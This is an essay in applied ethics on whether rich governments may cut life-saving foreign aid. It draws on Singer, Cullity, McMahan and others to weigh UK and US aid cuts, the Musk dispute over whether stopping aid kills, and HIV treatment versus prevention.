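The Foreign Office manages most of the remaining aid. *Little Britain or Great Britain?* (Hill, 2026) reports that the department's detailed plans in July 2026 showed its aid spending falling by a third in real terms over three years, with sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia losing the most. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that month, and his government has so far kept to fixed budgets.

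The UK government has not promised to spend even 0.3 percent of national income on aid. UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026) records a minister's answer on 27 November that the government set its aid budgets in cash, using older forecasts of national income, and will not adjust them automatically. The share may therefore be above or below 0.3 percent in any year. The minister's reason, that departments can plan better with a fixed sum, is fair, but a fixed sum is a smaller share of national income whenever the economy does better than expected. Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* calculates a shortfall of £412 million in 2027, or about £6 per resident. Even at $24,000 for each death prevented, the highest of the estimates for HIV treatment, that money would be enough to save more than 20,000 people.

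Defence is a much better reason to cut aid than opera houses or airliners. Armies exist to prevent severe harm, and a war in Europe would kill people in allied countries as well as British citizens. Protection from invasion is comparable in importance to the lives that aid saves, so even Singer's strong principle may allow moving the money. A consequentialist would also accept the move if the extra defence money prevented more harm than the aid did.

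Suppose that only a tenth of the money withdrawn, about 800 million dollars, would have paid for life-saving treatment, again at 24,000 dollars per death prevented. Roughly 33,000 more people would die each year. To prevent as many deaths, the extra defence spending would have to lower the yearly chance of a war that killed a million people by 3.3 percentage points. This is a lot to expect from an increase of about a tenth in one country's military budget. If all the dead would be British and the government counts a citizen's life as worth ten foreign lives, a third of a percentage point would be enough. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so nobody can show that a minister who believes in it is wrong.

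The weaker step in the government's argument is that the money had to come from aid. Even if Britain needed every pound for defence, aid was only about one-hundredth of public spending, and Starmer could have cut something else by the same amount, raised taxes or borrowed more. Since Britain could have had the extra defence anyway, cutting aid only spared it whichever of these the government would otherwise have done. If the alternative was a tax of £90 a head, we should compare the lost aid with that tax.

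Defenders of the decision can reply that this alternative was not really available. Labour had promised not to raise the main taxes on working people, lenders were watching the public finances, and every other programme had beneficiaries who vote. These constraints are real, but they do more to explain why the cut was politically easy than to show that sparing the aid would have been a serious sacrifice. Similarly, a passer-by might leave a child in the pond because his friends would complain about his being late, but their complaints would not make the rescue a serious sacrifice.

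### When the need comes back every day

One rescue may require only a small sacrifice, even though a lifetime of rescues requires a large one. Singer accepts this, and thinks people must keep cutting back until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life, such as their own children's education.

Timmerman (2015) argues in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* that Singer's pond supports this conclusion less than it seems to. People who say that the passer-by must save the child assume that such emergencies are rare, so he will ruin one suit and probably never face the choice again. Their judgment commits them to requiring that one sacrifice, but not to requiring it every day.

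Timmerman describes a woman called Lisa, whose bank calls to say that hackers are taking 200 dollars from her account every five minutes. The thefts will stop only when she goes to the bank, and it will not refund her. The bank is just across the street, but on the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child who will drown unless someone pulls the child out. Each rescue takes five minutes and so costs her 200 dollars. Once she enters the bank, all the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

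The strong principle requires Lisa to keep rescuing children, giving up her house, her car and her books, until she has only what she needs to stay healthy. It also forbids her to rebuild her life afterwards, because every day she must choose again between her new earnings and more children's lives. Timmerman asks whether she may, at least once in her remaining 80 years, stop the hackers early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. If she may, the strong principle is false, because a play is not nearly as important as a child's life. He thinks common sense allows her many such evenings, although he suspects that she must rescue a great many children.

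Convinced consequentialists will deny that Lisa may go. Timmerman accepts this, because his target is Singer's claim that people with ordinary moral views are already committed to the strong principle. He also answers the objection that intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable. If they are, he says, our intuition about Singer's pond is equally unreliable and can't support the principle. Timmerman acknowledges in a note that Singer has another defence, since he may find the principle convincing in itself and use the pond only to illustrate it.

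Logins (2016), in *Save the children!*, disputes the case and calls the common-sense intuitions behind it "putative". They are open to doubt, since one evening off seems little to ask when we think about Lisa's whole life, but monstrous when we picture her stepping past a particular child to catch the first act. Timmerman (2018), in *Save (some of) the Children*, answers each of Logins's criticisms and argues that one of them rests on a common misunderstanding of Singer's argument. Whichever of them is right, Lisa's case raises the question of whether we should judge the size of a sacrifice over a single day or over a whole life.

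Whether sacrifices are counted one at a time or together also matters to the moderate principle, since giving up one evening at the theatre may not be morally significant, but giving up all evenings out for life surely is.

### Each rescue alone or the running total

Cullity set out the problem in 1994. Suppose $D is a sum so large that you could refuse to pay it to save one life without doing wrong. You give $D to aid agencies in small amounts, perhaps saving a hundred people. You are now poorer, so a smaller sum, $D′, would be enough to excuse you from a single rescue. But saving the next person costs far less than $D′. If each rescue is judged on its own, you have to keep giving until one more small gift would be as great a sacrifice as $D would have been at the start.

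In his 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Cullity calls this the iterative approach, and its result the Extreme Demand, whereas an aggregative approach counts what you have already given. The case for iteration is stronger than it looks. Koltonski explains in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* that Cullity thinks a kind person helps someone because that person needs help, and "the thousand-and-first person" needs it as much as the first did. Having been generous to other children would not justify letting another child drown.

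Cullity still rejects the Extreme Demand. We ought to help people get many things besides survival, and it would be wrong to refuse a small effort that would reunite a family. But nobody has a duty to help someone do wrong, and we should not fix a gangster's jammed gun. Under the Extreme Demand, people act wrongly when they spend time and money on their families and careers instead of on saving lives. We would then have no duty to help them with their families and careers, which Cullity finds absurd. He concludes that people may keep the parts of life that others would have a duty to help them keep. He also imagines a world in which we met people in mortal danger everywhere we went, and thinks it more plausible that we could spend our mornings saving them and our afternoons living our own lives. In his chapter *Requirement* (2004), he describes his view as not puritanical but still demanding.

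In *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, a review of the book, Brand-Ballard finds a gap in this argument. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river. Some are yours and you stole the rest. Your own diamonds still give me some reason to fetch the bag, even if the theft gives me a stronger reason not to. Likewise, a person's interest in her friends and career could still be a reason to help her, even if she ought to spend more of her life helping others. If Brand-Ballard is right, Cullity has not refuted the Extreme Demand or answered his own defence of it in the first half of the book.

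The choice of method matters even more for a government, because it can divide almost any cost among so many people that each share looks negligible. A clinic programme that costs 50 million dollars comes to 15 cents per American. A minister who judged each programme of that size alone would never find one too expensive, and so would never have a reason to stop. The opposite mistake is to add up everything a country has ever given, which can make the sacrifice look larger than it is. The United States has spent more than 120 billion dollars on PEPFAR, but that comes to about 350 dollars per American over more than twenty years, and many of today's taxpayers were children when it began.

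It makes more sense to add up what a programme will cost one taxpayer over a lifetime. HIV drugs have to be bought every year, just as Lisa's children need rescuing every day. Treating one patient costs about 335 dollars a year, including clinics, tests and staff. If the United States paid the whole cost for the 20.5 million people whose treatment PEPFAR supports, it would spend about 6.9 billion dollars a year, or 20 dollars per American. Over 50 years of adult life, that is 1,000 dollars. Even on Cullity's more lenient way of counting, few people in a rich country could call this a great sacrifice. Funding other programmes that are equally justified would raise the total, but a government can add up those costs too.

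Lisa's ponds also never run out, whereas the emergency needs that donor governments face are large but finite. For 2025 the United Nations asked for about 47 billion dollars for humanitarian relief worldwide, which is 0.07 percent of the donor countries' combined income. A private donor could give away everything without making a visible difference to that total, but the donor governments together could have met it several times over from the aid they already gave.

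### When other donors walk away

Most donors did not try, which makes Liam Murphy's view relevant again. He holds that nobody owes more than a fair share, so if ten people each owe a tenth of the cost of a rescue and five refuse, the other five need not pay double.

Singer's answer is that idle bystanders would not excuse him from saving the child. This is a powerful argument when only one child is drowning, but it doesn't quite answer Murphy, who can say that a single passer-by's fair share is hard to define when there is one child to save and nobody else helps. The disagreement is clearer with two children and two bystanders. If the other bystander walks off after you have saved one child, Murphy's rule seems to let you walk off too, without saving the second, and almost nobody will accept that.

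Cullity's reply also argues that the rule goes wrong because it ignores a further duty. When some people abandon a shared task, those who are left must form a new group and divide the remaining work fairly among themselves, which raises each person's fair share. Arneson (2004), in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, also rejects limits based on what others do, but he argues that someone who acts wrongly by doing less than morality requires may not deserve blame if doing more would have been exceptionally hard.

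Britain earns about 6 percent of the donor countries' combined income, so its fair share of the United Nations appeal would be about 2.8 billion dollars, or 40 dollars per resident. If the United States gave nothing and the other donors divided the whole bill, Britain's share would rise to 5.2 billion, or 75 dollars per resident. Murphy would require Britain to pay the first amount, and Cullity the second. Both are well below what Britain will spend on aid in total, even at 0.3 percent of national income. The fair-share view would excuse Britain from paying the other 35 dollars per resident, but only if it had already paid the first 40.

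American withdrawal accounts for three-quarters of the fall in aid in 2025. A donor that was giving its full share might fairly say that it need not fill the gap, but Murphy's view doesn't allow a donor to fall below its own share because another has. Germany, France and Japan all cut aid at the same time as the United States, and a fair-share principle can't justify those cuts unless they had been giving more than their share before.

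Consequentialists draw almost the opposite lesson from a withdrawal. When a large donor leaves, some excellent programmes lose their funding, so the next dollar from anyone else will probably do more good than it did the year before. Their main worry is that if others always fill the gap, governments will learn that they can leave without consequences. This is a reason to hold back only if doing so would bring the absent donor back, and patients who have lost their drugs can't wait long while other donors find out whether it will.

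### A limit that belongs to people

Many philosophers resist the Extreme Demand because they think a person needs room to live her own life, an idea Koltonski calls the Basic Thought. A person whose duties decide everything she does is "morally little more than an agent of rescue", even if no single duty costs her much. The examples of Cullity's free afternoons and Lisa's evening at the theatre both rely on this idea.

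A state has no free time, friends or ambitions to give up, and its fire brigades already rescue people full-time. A government therefore can't claim protection against such sacrifices for itself, although it can claim it for the citizens who pay. But a modest tax leaves the taxpayer's way of life intact, as it does for Tesón's opera lover. Lisa has to think about the ponds every day, whereas a taxpayer who loses 250 dollars a year to aid can forget about it.

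Nations arguably have projects too. A national health service, public libraries and even an opera house can matter as shared achievements, and a country that gave them all up to save lives abroad would lose something its citizens value as part of their own lives. Cullity's test works quite well here. A country may keep its libraries, because if a flood destroyed a poor town's library, others would have good reason to help rebuild it. It's much harder to think that anyone would have a duty to help a country that had lost its supersonic airliner.

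A government faces a limit that a private donor doesn't, because its own citizens have claims on the money it could spend on aid. But their claims give it no reason to protect spending that nobody needs.

In *Oughts and Cans*, Lichtenberg doubts that the language of personal duty suits the problem of world poverty at all, and would rather look to institutions that change the circumstances in which people act. A tax is one such institution, since it spares each citizen from deciding, gift by gift, when she has done enough.

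Koltonski thinks Singer's demanding conclusion may be right, but he takes the Basic Thought to show that if the world's institutions leave so many people in desperate need that an affluent person's duties take over her life, she is wronged too. Her entitlement to a life of her own doesn't reduce what she owes, but it gives her a complaint against whoever is responsible for the need. Taxpayers in a country that pays more because other governments have stopped paying have the same complaint against those governments, but not against the patients.

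## Stopping a programme compared with never starting it

A patient whose HIV drugs stop arriving may have a complaint that an equally sick patient who never received any does not. Consequentialists think the difference between losing treatment and never getting it does not matter in itself. If a government could save 1,000 people by continuing one programme, or 1,001 others by replacing it with a new one, and the change itself did no damage, they would favour switching. In common-sense morality, it also matters whether the government does harm by stopping or only allows it, because most people think that doing harm needs a much stronger justification.

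In Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. She may drive on, because the two will die if she stops for him. But if the boulder were blocking her road, it would be wrong to push it onto him to get through, even though one man dies and two live in both cases. Ending an aid programme is hard to classify because it resembles both cases. Officials have to act to end it, as the rescuer does when she pushes the boulder, but what they are doing is withdrawing their own help.

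### Foot's four relations

The modern debate began with a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. She thought that what matters is how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* distinguishes four such relations in her work, and the pond can illustrate them:

- Initiating a harmful sequence means setting it going, as when a man pushes the child into the pond.
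- Sustaining it means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. The child has drifted to where she can almost touch the bottom, and the man shoves her back into deep water.
- Enabling it means removing something that would have stopped it. A floating log is holding the child up, and the man pulls it away.
- Forbearing to prevent it means not taking a step that would have stopped it, as when the man sees her drowning and walks on.

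Foot counts initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and enabling it or forbearing to prevent it as allowing harm. She explains the moral difference by rights. Our right not to be interfered with is stronger than our right to be helped, so interfering with someone usually needs more justification than withholding goods or services. A person can also do harm by failing to act. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the play, and we would not say that he merely allowed it to be spoiled.

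On this account, a government that cancels an HIV programme enables deaths, and so allows harm, because it infected nobody and only removed what was holding the disease back. But a man who pulls away the log keeping a child afloat also only enables her death, and he seems hardly better than one who pushes her into the water.

### McMahan's test for withdrawn aid

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a protection is sometimes killing and sometimes letting die. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) compares cases to find out what makes the difference. In one example, someone leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net that stands on its own. If the jumper's enemy snatches the net away, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch other people who are about to fall, he lets the jumper die.

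McMahan's explanation depends on who provided the aid and whether it was already working without further help. Someone who withdraws aid lets the other person die, rather than killing them, if he provided the aid or is acting for whoever did, and the aid either was not yet working or needed more from him to keep working. If the aid was already working and needed nothing more from the provider, withdrawing it is killing, even if the provider does it. An outsider who removes somebody else's aid also kills.

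One of his examples, Impoverished Village, resembles a budget decision. You have given your accountant full power over your money, and you learn that because of a misunderstanding he is about to donate 10 percent of your income to save people in a remote, poor village. You phone to stop him. Almost nobody would say that you killed the villagers, although you acted to stop the money and they would have lived if you hadn't. The money was yours and had not yet reached them. A government that cancels a planned grant is in this position, but one that stops treating people who already depend on it may not be.

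Samuel Rickless, who defends the view that all such removals count as allowing harm, thinks we misjudge the net case because the enemy is malicious. Woollard answers with a case in which the motive is equally good whoever owns the net. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. He may take his own net from under a stranger, but not one that belongs to the stranger.

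Woollard also describes a man who takes back his own net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. She says many people would call this murder, but would not if he had refused to put the net there. She still classifies taking it back as allowing harm. She thinks people are reacting to a separate distinction, between harm that occurs because someone acted and harm that occurs because someone did not. If she is right, stopping a programme to save a little money may be worse than never having funded it, even if both only allow deaths.

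### Pills, a stockroom and a well

HIV drugs keep patients alive, but the aid is never complete because patients must take them for life. A donor that stops buying the drugs withdraws its own contribution from an unfinished rescue, so on McMahan's test it lets the patients die rather than killing them. This conclusion applies only to the aid the donor was supplying. If the donor also ordered local nurses to stop handing out drugs that the health ministry had paid for, it would be taking away someone else's aid.

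Taking back drugs that a donor has already delivered is different from declining to send more. Suppose a clinic owns enough pills to treat its patients for three months. Treatment during that time needs nothing more from the donor, so a donor that seized the pills or had them locked up would be killing anyone who died as a result. If the donor didn't replace the pills after the three months, it would only be withholding further aid.

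If the pills are still in the donor's own warehouse, withholding them counts under the test as letting people die, the milder verdict, because the aid has not yet begun to work. A speaker in a discussion published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described goods sitting unused in warehouses after the American cuts "as children die". Gizmodo's *The Headlines That Elon Musk Says Don't Exist* (2026) includes a Washington Post report from September 2025 about children who died waiting for life-saving drugs that the freeze had stranded. Holding back drugs already bought and shipped saves almost nothing, so even if it is only letting people die, it is about the least excusable way of doing so.

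A finished well is the clearest case on the other side. Villagers can draw water from it without further help. A donor that came back and filled it in would be killing those who then died from drinking dirty water, even though it had paid for the well. If the pump broke years later and the donor declined to mend it, the donor would be letting people die.

These verdicts depend heavily on ownership. McMahan says aid that needs no further action from anyone can still fail to be self-sustaining if it uses resources that belong to the giver. A donor that kept legal title to the well could then fill it in and claim to be merely withdrawing its own aid. The Stanford entry notes a similar difficulty about an executioner who owns the trap door under an innocent man. If he opens it, McMahan's account may imply that he only lets the man hang.

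### Whether the test assumes what it should explain

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) that this dependence on ownership undermines McMahan's account. They object that "resources that properly belong to the Provider" are just resources he may rightfully use as he likes. So McMahan seems to classify a withdrawal as letting die because it is permissible, and it would then be circular to argue that it is permissible because it is letting die.

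One account defines letting something happen without using moral terms. You let something happen if it will happen unless you make some change, and you knowingly decide not to make that change. A mother who does not feed her baby lets it die, which is terribly wrong. Someone who switches off a life-support machine makes a change, so he causes the death, whether or not the machine is his. On this account, the disease is still what kills the patient, and causing a death in this way can be permissible. The account also rejects as absurd the claim that it could never be permissible to withdraw aid that it was permissible never to give.

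Their best example starts from McMahan's acceptance that a man who takes fish he has bred out of his own aquarium lets them die, whereas a man who takes fish out of the sea kills them. If one fish from the sea has slipped into the aquarium, then on this view the owner who empties it kills that fish and lets the others die.

McMahan can reply with the case of a rescuer who swims out to a drowning man and has to push him off because the man is panicking and drowning them both. It seems absurd to say that trying to help has made the rescuer a killer. Governments would also have a reason not to begin any treatment programme if ending it made them killers. Persson and Savulescu answer that the rescuer need not mind being called a killer if pushing the man off is no worse than never having swum out.

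Their definition has awkward results for aid too. They say that walking out of a warm shelter into a blizzard causes your death, whereas staying inside and not feeding the fire lets you die. By the same reasoning, a government that cancels a grant in August causes deaths, whereas one that does not renew it when it expires in September lets people die. It is hard to believe that this difference matters much to the patients or to anyone judging the government. Persson and Savulescu would agree, because they think the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance.

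### Whose aid an official stops

McMahan's question about who provided the aid matters here because the body that pays for aid is often not the body that stops it. When a legislature votes to end a programme, the provider is withdrawing its own help, and an official who carries out the vote is acting for the provider. An official who stops a programme against the legislature's decision resembles the enemy who takes the firefighter's net. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved", and reaches a similar result. He thinks this is normally no worse than letting someone die, but is worse if the person doing it does not own what the victim needs.

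Such an official also can't argue that the rescue would cost him too much, because the legislature has already decided that taxpayers will pay for it. He only has to leave the programme alone.

The American freeze, in which President Trump stopped money that Congress had approved, falls between the clear cases. His defenders can say that he is an elected official whose job is to carry out spending laws, so he had the authority to pause the money for review. Congress later cancelled part of the money, which made that part of the cut the provider's own decision. But the vote came about six months after the freeze and could not authorise what had already happened. Salon's *A whole new level of cruelty* (2025) pointed out at the time that if Republicans wished to phase out aid, Congress could pass a budget to do so, and the groups that relied on it could at least look for other money.

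American constitutional law bears on whether an official who withdrew aid from a patient in Zambia killed her, because it settles who had the right to withdraw that aid. The patient has a grievance whether or not the official had authority. If the official did not, the voters and legislators who decided to help her have one too.

### The quarrel over Elon Musk

This distinction became the subject of a public argument about Elon Musk, who led the administration's Department of Government Efficiency in early 2025 and boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". Fortune (2025) reported that Bill Gates had accused him of "killing the world's poorest children", and that Musk called Gates a liar. Ro Khanna's remark about children sentenced to death revived the dispute in June 2026. According to Fox News, Khanna wanted Congress to subpoena Musk, who replied that it was "time to sue this liar".

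Musk challenged his critics to name one person who had died. Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist, named several. In The Star's *The kids Musk claims never died* (2026), he writes about Jibia, a ten-year-old Ugandan girl who ranked third in a class of 58. Her local clinic had run out of two-dollar bed nets and malaria drugs because of the cuts, and she died of malaria in July 2025. Health workers told Kristof that she would have been fine without the cuts.

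Many of Musk's defenders then turned from whether anyone had died to arguing that not saving people is different from killing them. If it were the same, they said, everybody who fails to give to charity would be a killer. *The Twitter Foreign Aid Madness*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, answers that Musk was stopping a rescue that others had paid for, rather than declining to give away his own money. If you order an ambulance driver to stop on the way to hospital and the patient dies, you are responsible for killing him. The same seems true if you take control of a hospital by legally dubious means and tell the staff to stop treating people.

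The analogies are good, but they work only if Musk had no right to give the order. An owner who closes a hospital for lack of money does not obviously kill the patients, though he ought to arrange their transfer. The essay calls the cuts illegal in one place and a legal grey zone in another, and the hospital comparison is much weaker if their legality is unclear.

The essay also proposes a test, which is whether the alleged victims would have been alive if the accused had not acted. If a person who never donates had never been born, the same people would have died, whereas without Musk, the essay argues, many more would be alive. The test separates Musk from the non-donor, but it has known faults. In an example by the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, a Gestapo officer tortures a prisoner to death, and a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. The officer is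 plainly still a killer, even though the prisoner would have died without him. So Musk could not clear himself by showing that other officials would have cut the aid without him.

The test favours the defenders when applied to a whole country. If the United States had never existed, it would not have paid for anyone's HIV drugs, and many of the patients would have died years ago. By this standard, therefore, a country that ends its own aid does not kill, even if an official who stops it without permission does. The essay's author acknowledges that the test is only a rough guide and concludes that what Musk did was probably more like killing than like failing to donate, but not quite the same as either.

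One can also accept the comparison between Musk and people who don't donate. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, the American philosopher James Rachels argued that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, though he admitted that this may at first seem "wildly implausible". On his view, the comparison doesn't excuse Musk. It only shows that many other people are also behaving very badly.

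The commentator Konstantin Kisin objected that governments could never cut any spending if one sad case were enough to condemn a cut. This is a fair point about budget debates, since almost every large policy change leads to some deaths. But Kristof named the children to refute the claim that nobody had died. *How Many People Did DOGE Really Kill?*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, rejects the charge that Musk has already killed millions, but says that he recklessly cut off life-saving aid and left no time to sort good programmes from bad. The charge of recklessness does not depend on whether he killed anyone in the philosophers' sense.

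### The respirator

Jonathan Baron, an American psychologist who studies moral judgment, thinks many people would see a cut to life-saving aid as killing, even when a legislature makes it. In *Why cutting life-saving foreign aid could look bad* (2025), a post on his blog Judgment Misguided, he discusses the bill under which Congress cancelled aid money it had already approved. The money would have continued if Congress had done nothing, so he regards the bill as an action, like pulling the plug on a respirator that is keeping someone alive. He doesn't think people would accept the excuse that we can't identify the victims.

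Baron bases this on his own experiment, in which participants were not very concerned when people failed to help foreigners but were much more upset when someone's action directly harmed foreigners. He warns that the experimental setting differed from real life. The argument also has a gap, because the experiment concerned direct harm and it is disputed whether withdrawing aid counts as direct harm.

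Medical ethics does not support Baron's use of the respirator comparison. *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (Bronner 2018) describes what it calls the Standard View, on which a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die and does not kill him. McMahan accepts this for a doctor who acts with official sanction, but not for the patient's enemy who sneaks in and turns off the machine. We therefore can't draw a conclusion from the comparison without knowing who turns off the respirator and why. Doctors usually withdraw treatment because the patient has refused it or can no longer benefit, whereas people on HIV drugs want to keep taking them and can live for decades if they do.

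Other experiments give reason for caution about how people use these words. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and his colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral view of an act affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. People who already think the aid cuts are wicked will then be more likely than people who approve of them to call the cuts killing rather than a failure to save. Persson and Savulescu suspect McMahan of this mistake.

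People's answers also depend on what they take as the starting point. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When they told a different group that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22 percent chose it. An aid cut can likewise look like a loss if the starting point is last year's budget, or like the end of a gift if the starting point is no aid. Some philosophers have concluded that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is an illusion of this kind. Frances Kamm disagrees. She imagines driving five people to hospital for medicine that will protect them from a plague of poisonous snakes. She says the driver may not run over a healthy person who is blocking the road, even though the five also stand to lose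 their lives.

Christian Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Gerhard Øverland found that people treat removing a barrier to harm as distinct from both doing harm and allowing it. Barry and Øverland argue that someone must give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing a harm, and more still to avoid doing one. This view fits aid cuts better than either slogan in the Musk dispute. A government would need a better excuse for ending treatment than for never having offered it, but not as good an excuse as it would need for poisoning someone.

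### Promises, reliance and notice

A government can wrong people by stopping a programme abruptly even if it kills nobody, most clearly by breaking a promise. The United States paid some charities and contractors late for work it had agreed to fund, but few patients had any such agreement. Persuasion's *Trump's Wrecking Ball Comes for Foreign Aid* notes that President Kennedy's 1961 order creating USAID spoke of "our moral obligations", but such a general statement is not a promise to anyone in particular.

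The patients' better claim is that they and others relied on the help. Suppose a passer-by wades towards the drowning child, and everybody else walks on because someone is already helping. If he then turns back, he leaves the child worse off than if he had never stopped, even though he promised nothing. For this reason, American courts can hold a person liable for beginning a rescue and leaving the victim worse off. Similarly, when a donor runs a country's HIV clinics for twenty years, the health ministry and other donors spend their money elsewhere. Before the donor leaves, it should at least make sure that they know and have time to come back.

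Stopping can also leave a patient physically worse off than if nobody had treated her. Persson and Savulescu imagine a drug to which the body adapts so completely that the patient dies of shock when the supply ends. They count stopping that drug as killing, because it produces a new cause of death. HIV drugs do not have this effect, and a woman who took them for ten years has usually gained ten years of life. But interrupted treatment can produce drug-resistant strains of the virus, which harms both her and anyone she infects.

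Some of the women affected by the freeze were participants in overseas clinical trials rather than patients in need of rescue. In *Allow Me A Brief Burst Of Angry Moralizing*, the journalist Jesse Singal complains that the administration left medical devices inside them. If a device injures one of these women, whoever paid for its insertion helped start the sequence that led to the harm. This resembles a case in which a woman has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the man who is about to drink from it. Nathan Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. By the same reasoning, removing the devices should have come before almost any other use of the aid budget.

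Most of these wrongs can be avoided at little cost. Singal says that the administration could have written legislation, worked with the agencies to shrink them sensibly, and given other aid groups notice so that they could take over. Persuasion describes an alternative in which local partners prepare for a programme's end and then carry out careful transition plans. Another year of treatment for every patient PEPFAR supports would cost about 20 dollars per American. This would be a single payment, so it would not raise the worry about endless demands on taxpayers.

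Notice that a programme will end has to be long enough for others to prepare. *Plan to dismantle PEPFAR must be stopped*, by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, calls the administration's proposed schedule for winding down PEPFAR "unfeasible" because national health systems need time to prepare for such large changes. *The upcoming PEPFAR cut will kill millions* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who writes that untreated HIV kills babies within two to six months. A 90-day pause that an adult might survive could kill an infant before the review was over.

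Consequentialists have reason to prefer a gradual handover, since it saves lives and keeps clinics and supply chains intact. On the everyday view, fair notice also meets much of what a donor owes to people who relied on it, but it does not satisfy the duty of rescue. If nobody can take over, the patients will die when the notice period ends, and saving them may still cost the donor very little.

### If a cut is only a failure to save

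Even if McMahan's test is right, and a legislature that ends its own aid after fair notice only lets people die, it can still be to blame under ordinary morality, although Musk's defenders treated such a verdict as an acquittal. Rachels imagined two men who want to kill their young cousins. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people see little moral difference between the two men.

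Warren Quinn defended the distinction between doing and allowing, but thought that it affects how strong a justification someone needs, not how badly they act without one. He compared it to privacy. The police may enter your home on grounds that would not excuse a neighbour, but if they break in without justification, they act at least as badly as the neighbour would. A government that lets people die to save a trivial sum may therefore be as much at fault as one that kills them.

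Whether stopping aid kills people or only lets them die matters more when the government has a serious reason for the cut. Britain may be able to defend moving money from aid to its armed forces if the move only lets people die. If it killed them, a small gain in security would fall far short of justifying it, just as Britain could not justify killing foreigners to sell their belongings and buy tanks. McMahan himself doubts that the distinction can matter so much. He finds it hard to believe that how a person brings about a result could matter more than a whole human life.

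If stopping a programme counts as letting people die, the blame also falls on other rich countries, which could have paid for the HIV patients the United States supported and did not. If the only wrong is failing to save people, a country that never helped is as guilty as one that stopped, except for what the country that stopped owes to people who relied on it. This gives the remark about non-donors some force, but it counts against the other countries and does not excuse the cut.

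Failing to save someone at small cost can also increase what a government owes her later. Barry and Øverland (2014), in *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, imagine Bill, who sees a child in a calm stretch of river. He ought to bear a cost of up to 10 units to save her, and he could do it at a cost of 1 by throwing her a float, but he does nothing. The current carries her into rough water, where saving her would cost him 15. An innocent newcomer would be allowed to refuse, but they think Bill would not, because his earlier failure to help is part of the reason the rescue has become hard. They consider adding the 9 units he wrongly saved to the original 10, which would require him to bear up to 19, but they think simple addition is too crude and the true figure might be higher.

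An HIV patient who loses a treatment costing 335 dollars a year may come back with tuberculosis and need months in hospital. The government that stopped her pills could not then justify refusing her care by saying it had become too expensive to count as an easy rescue. It might fairly ask for some credit for the years when it paid. Barry and Øverland think that when a second bystander tries to save a child and fails, the effort counts in her favour and limits how much more she has to do.

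## Choosing whom to help when money is limited

No aid budget can pay for every rescue that would be cheap on its own. A minister who has accepted the duty and set a budget may have to choose between treating a patient who will die this year without drugs and preventing several people from catching the same disease and dying later. Donors faced this choice in the early 2000s when deciding whether to fund HIV drugs for Africa. Consequentialists would spend each dollar where it prevents the most harm, but common-sense morality gives people in visible, immediate danger a special claim to help. The example of the child drowning in a pond can't settle which view is right, because the passer-by has only one child to save and no better use for his time.

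### The case against treating HIV

In May 2002 the health economist Elliot Marseille and two colleagues compared HIV treatment with prevention in The Lancet (summarized in UCSF 2002). They measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years, each roughly one year of healthy life. They assumed that a year of treatment gained one such year and cost 350 dollars, the lowest price then offered for the drugs. They left out the cost of clinics and staff and assumed that patients never missed a pill, both of which favoured treatment. Six kinds of prevention, including safer blood transfusions and drugs that stop mothers infecting their babies, cost an average of 12.50 dollars per healthy year. So 350,000 dollars could buy 1,000 healthy years through treatment or 28,000 through prevention.

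Marseille wanted rich countries to pay for both HIV prevention and treatment. He said a dime a day from every American, about 10 billion dollars a year, would cover prevention and a good deal of treatment. Until donors paid that much, he thought the money should go where it saved the most lives. Many economists agreed. Emily Oster wrote in Forbes in 2005 that "treating HIV doesn't pay", and a 2006 World Bank volume ranked treatment 45th of 60 ways to fight the main killers in poor countries. Andrew Natsios, the Bush administration's top aid official, made a worse argument against treatment. According to Physicians for Human Rights, he doubted in 2001 that Africans could follow the drug schedules, and spoke of people who had "never seen a clock or a watch".

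Collier describes a quarrel in which economists calculated which use of public money would save more lives, while campaigning charities saw identifiable people facing avoidable deaths and a plain duty to rescue them. He sides with the charities. A letter replying to Marseille on the website of MSF (Doctors Without Borders) contained a different objection, that neither drug prices nor donors' budgets were fixed. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for 15 billion dollars over five years for PEPFAR, which would treat two million people.

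### What the economists missed

The economist Justin Sandefur returned to the dispute in Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He thinks his profession trusted weak evidence for cheap prevention. Oster had estimated that treating other sexually transmitted infections, which make HIV easier to catch, would save a year of life for $3.67. Her figure came from a trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, that cut new HIV infections by 40 percent. A 2019 review of nine such trials found that only the Mwanza trial had worked. Two of the six kinds of prevention in Marseille's average were programmes to control these infections, so that average is doubtful too.

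Treatment turned out to be a form of prevention, because patients who take the drugs reliably almost never infect anyone else. Marseille and one of his original co-authors later studied treatment as prevention in Kahn, Marseille and colleagues (2011), *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention*.

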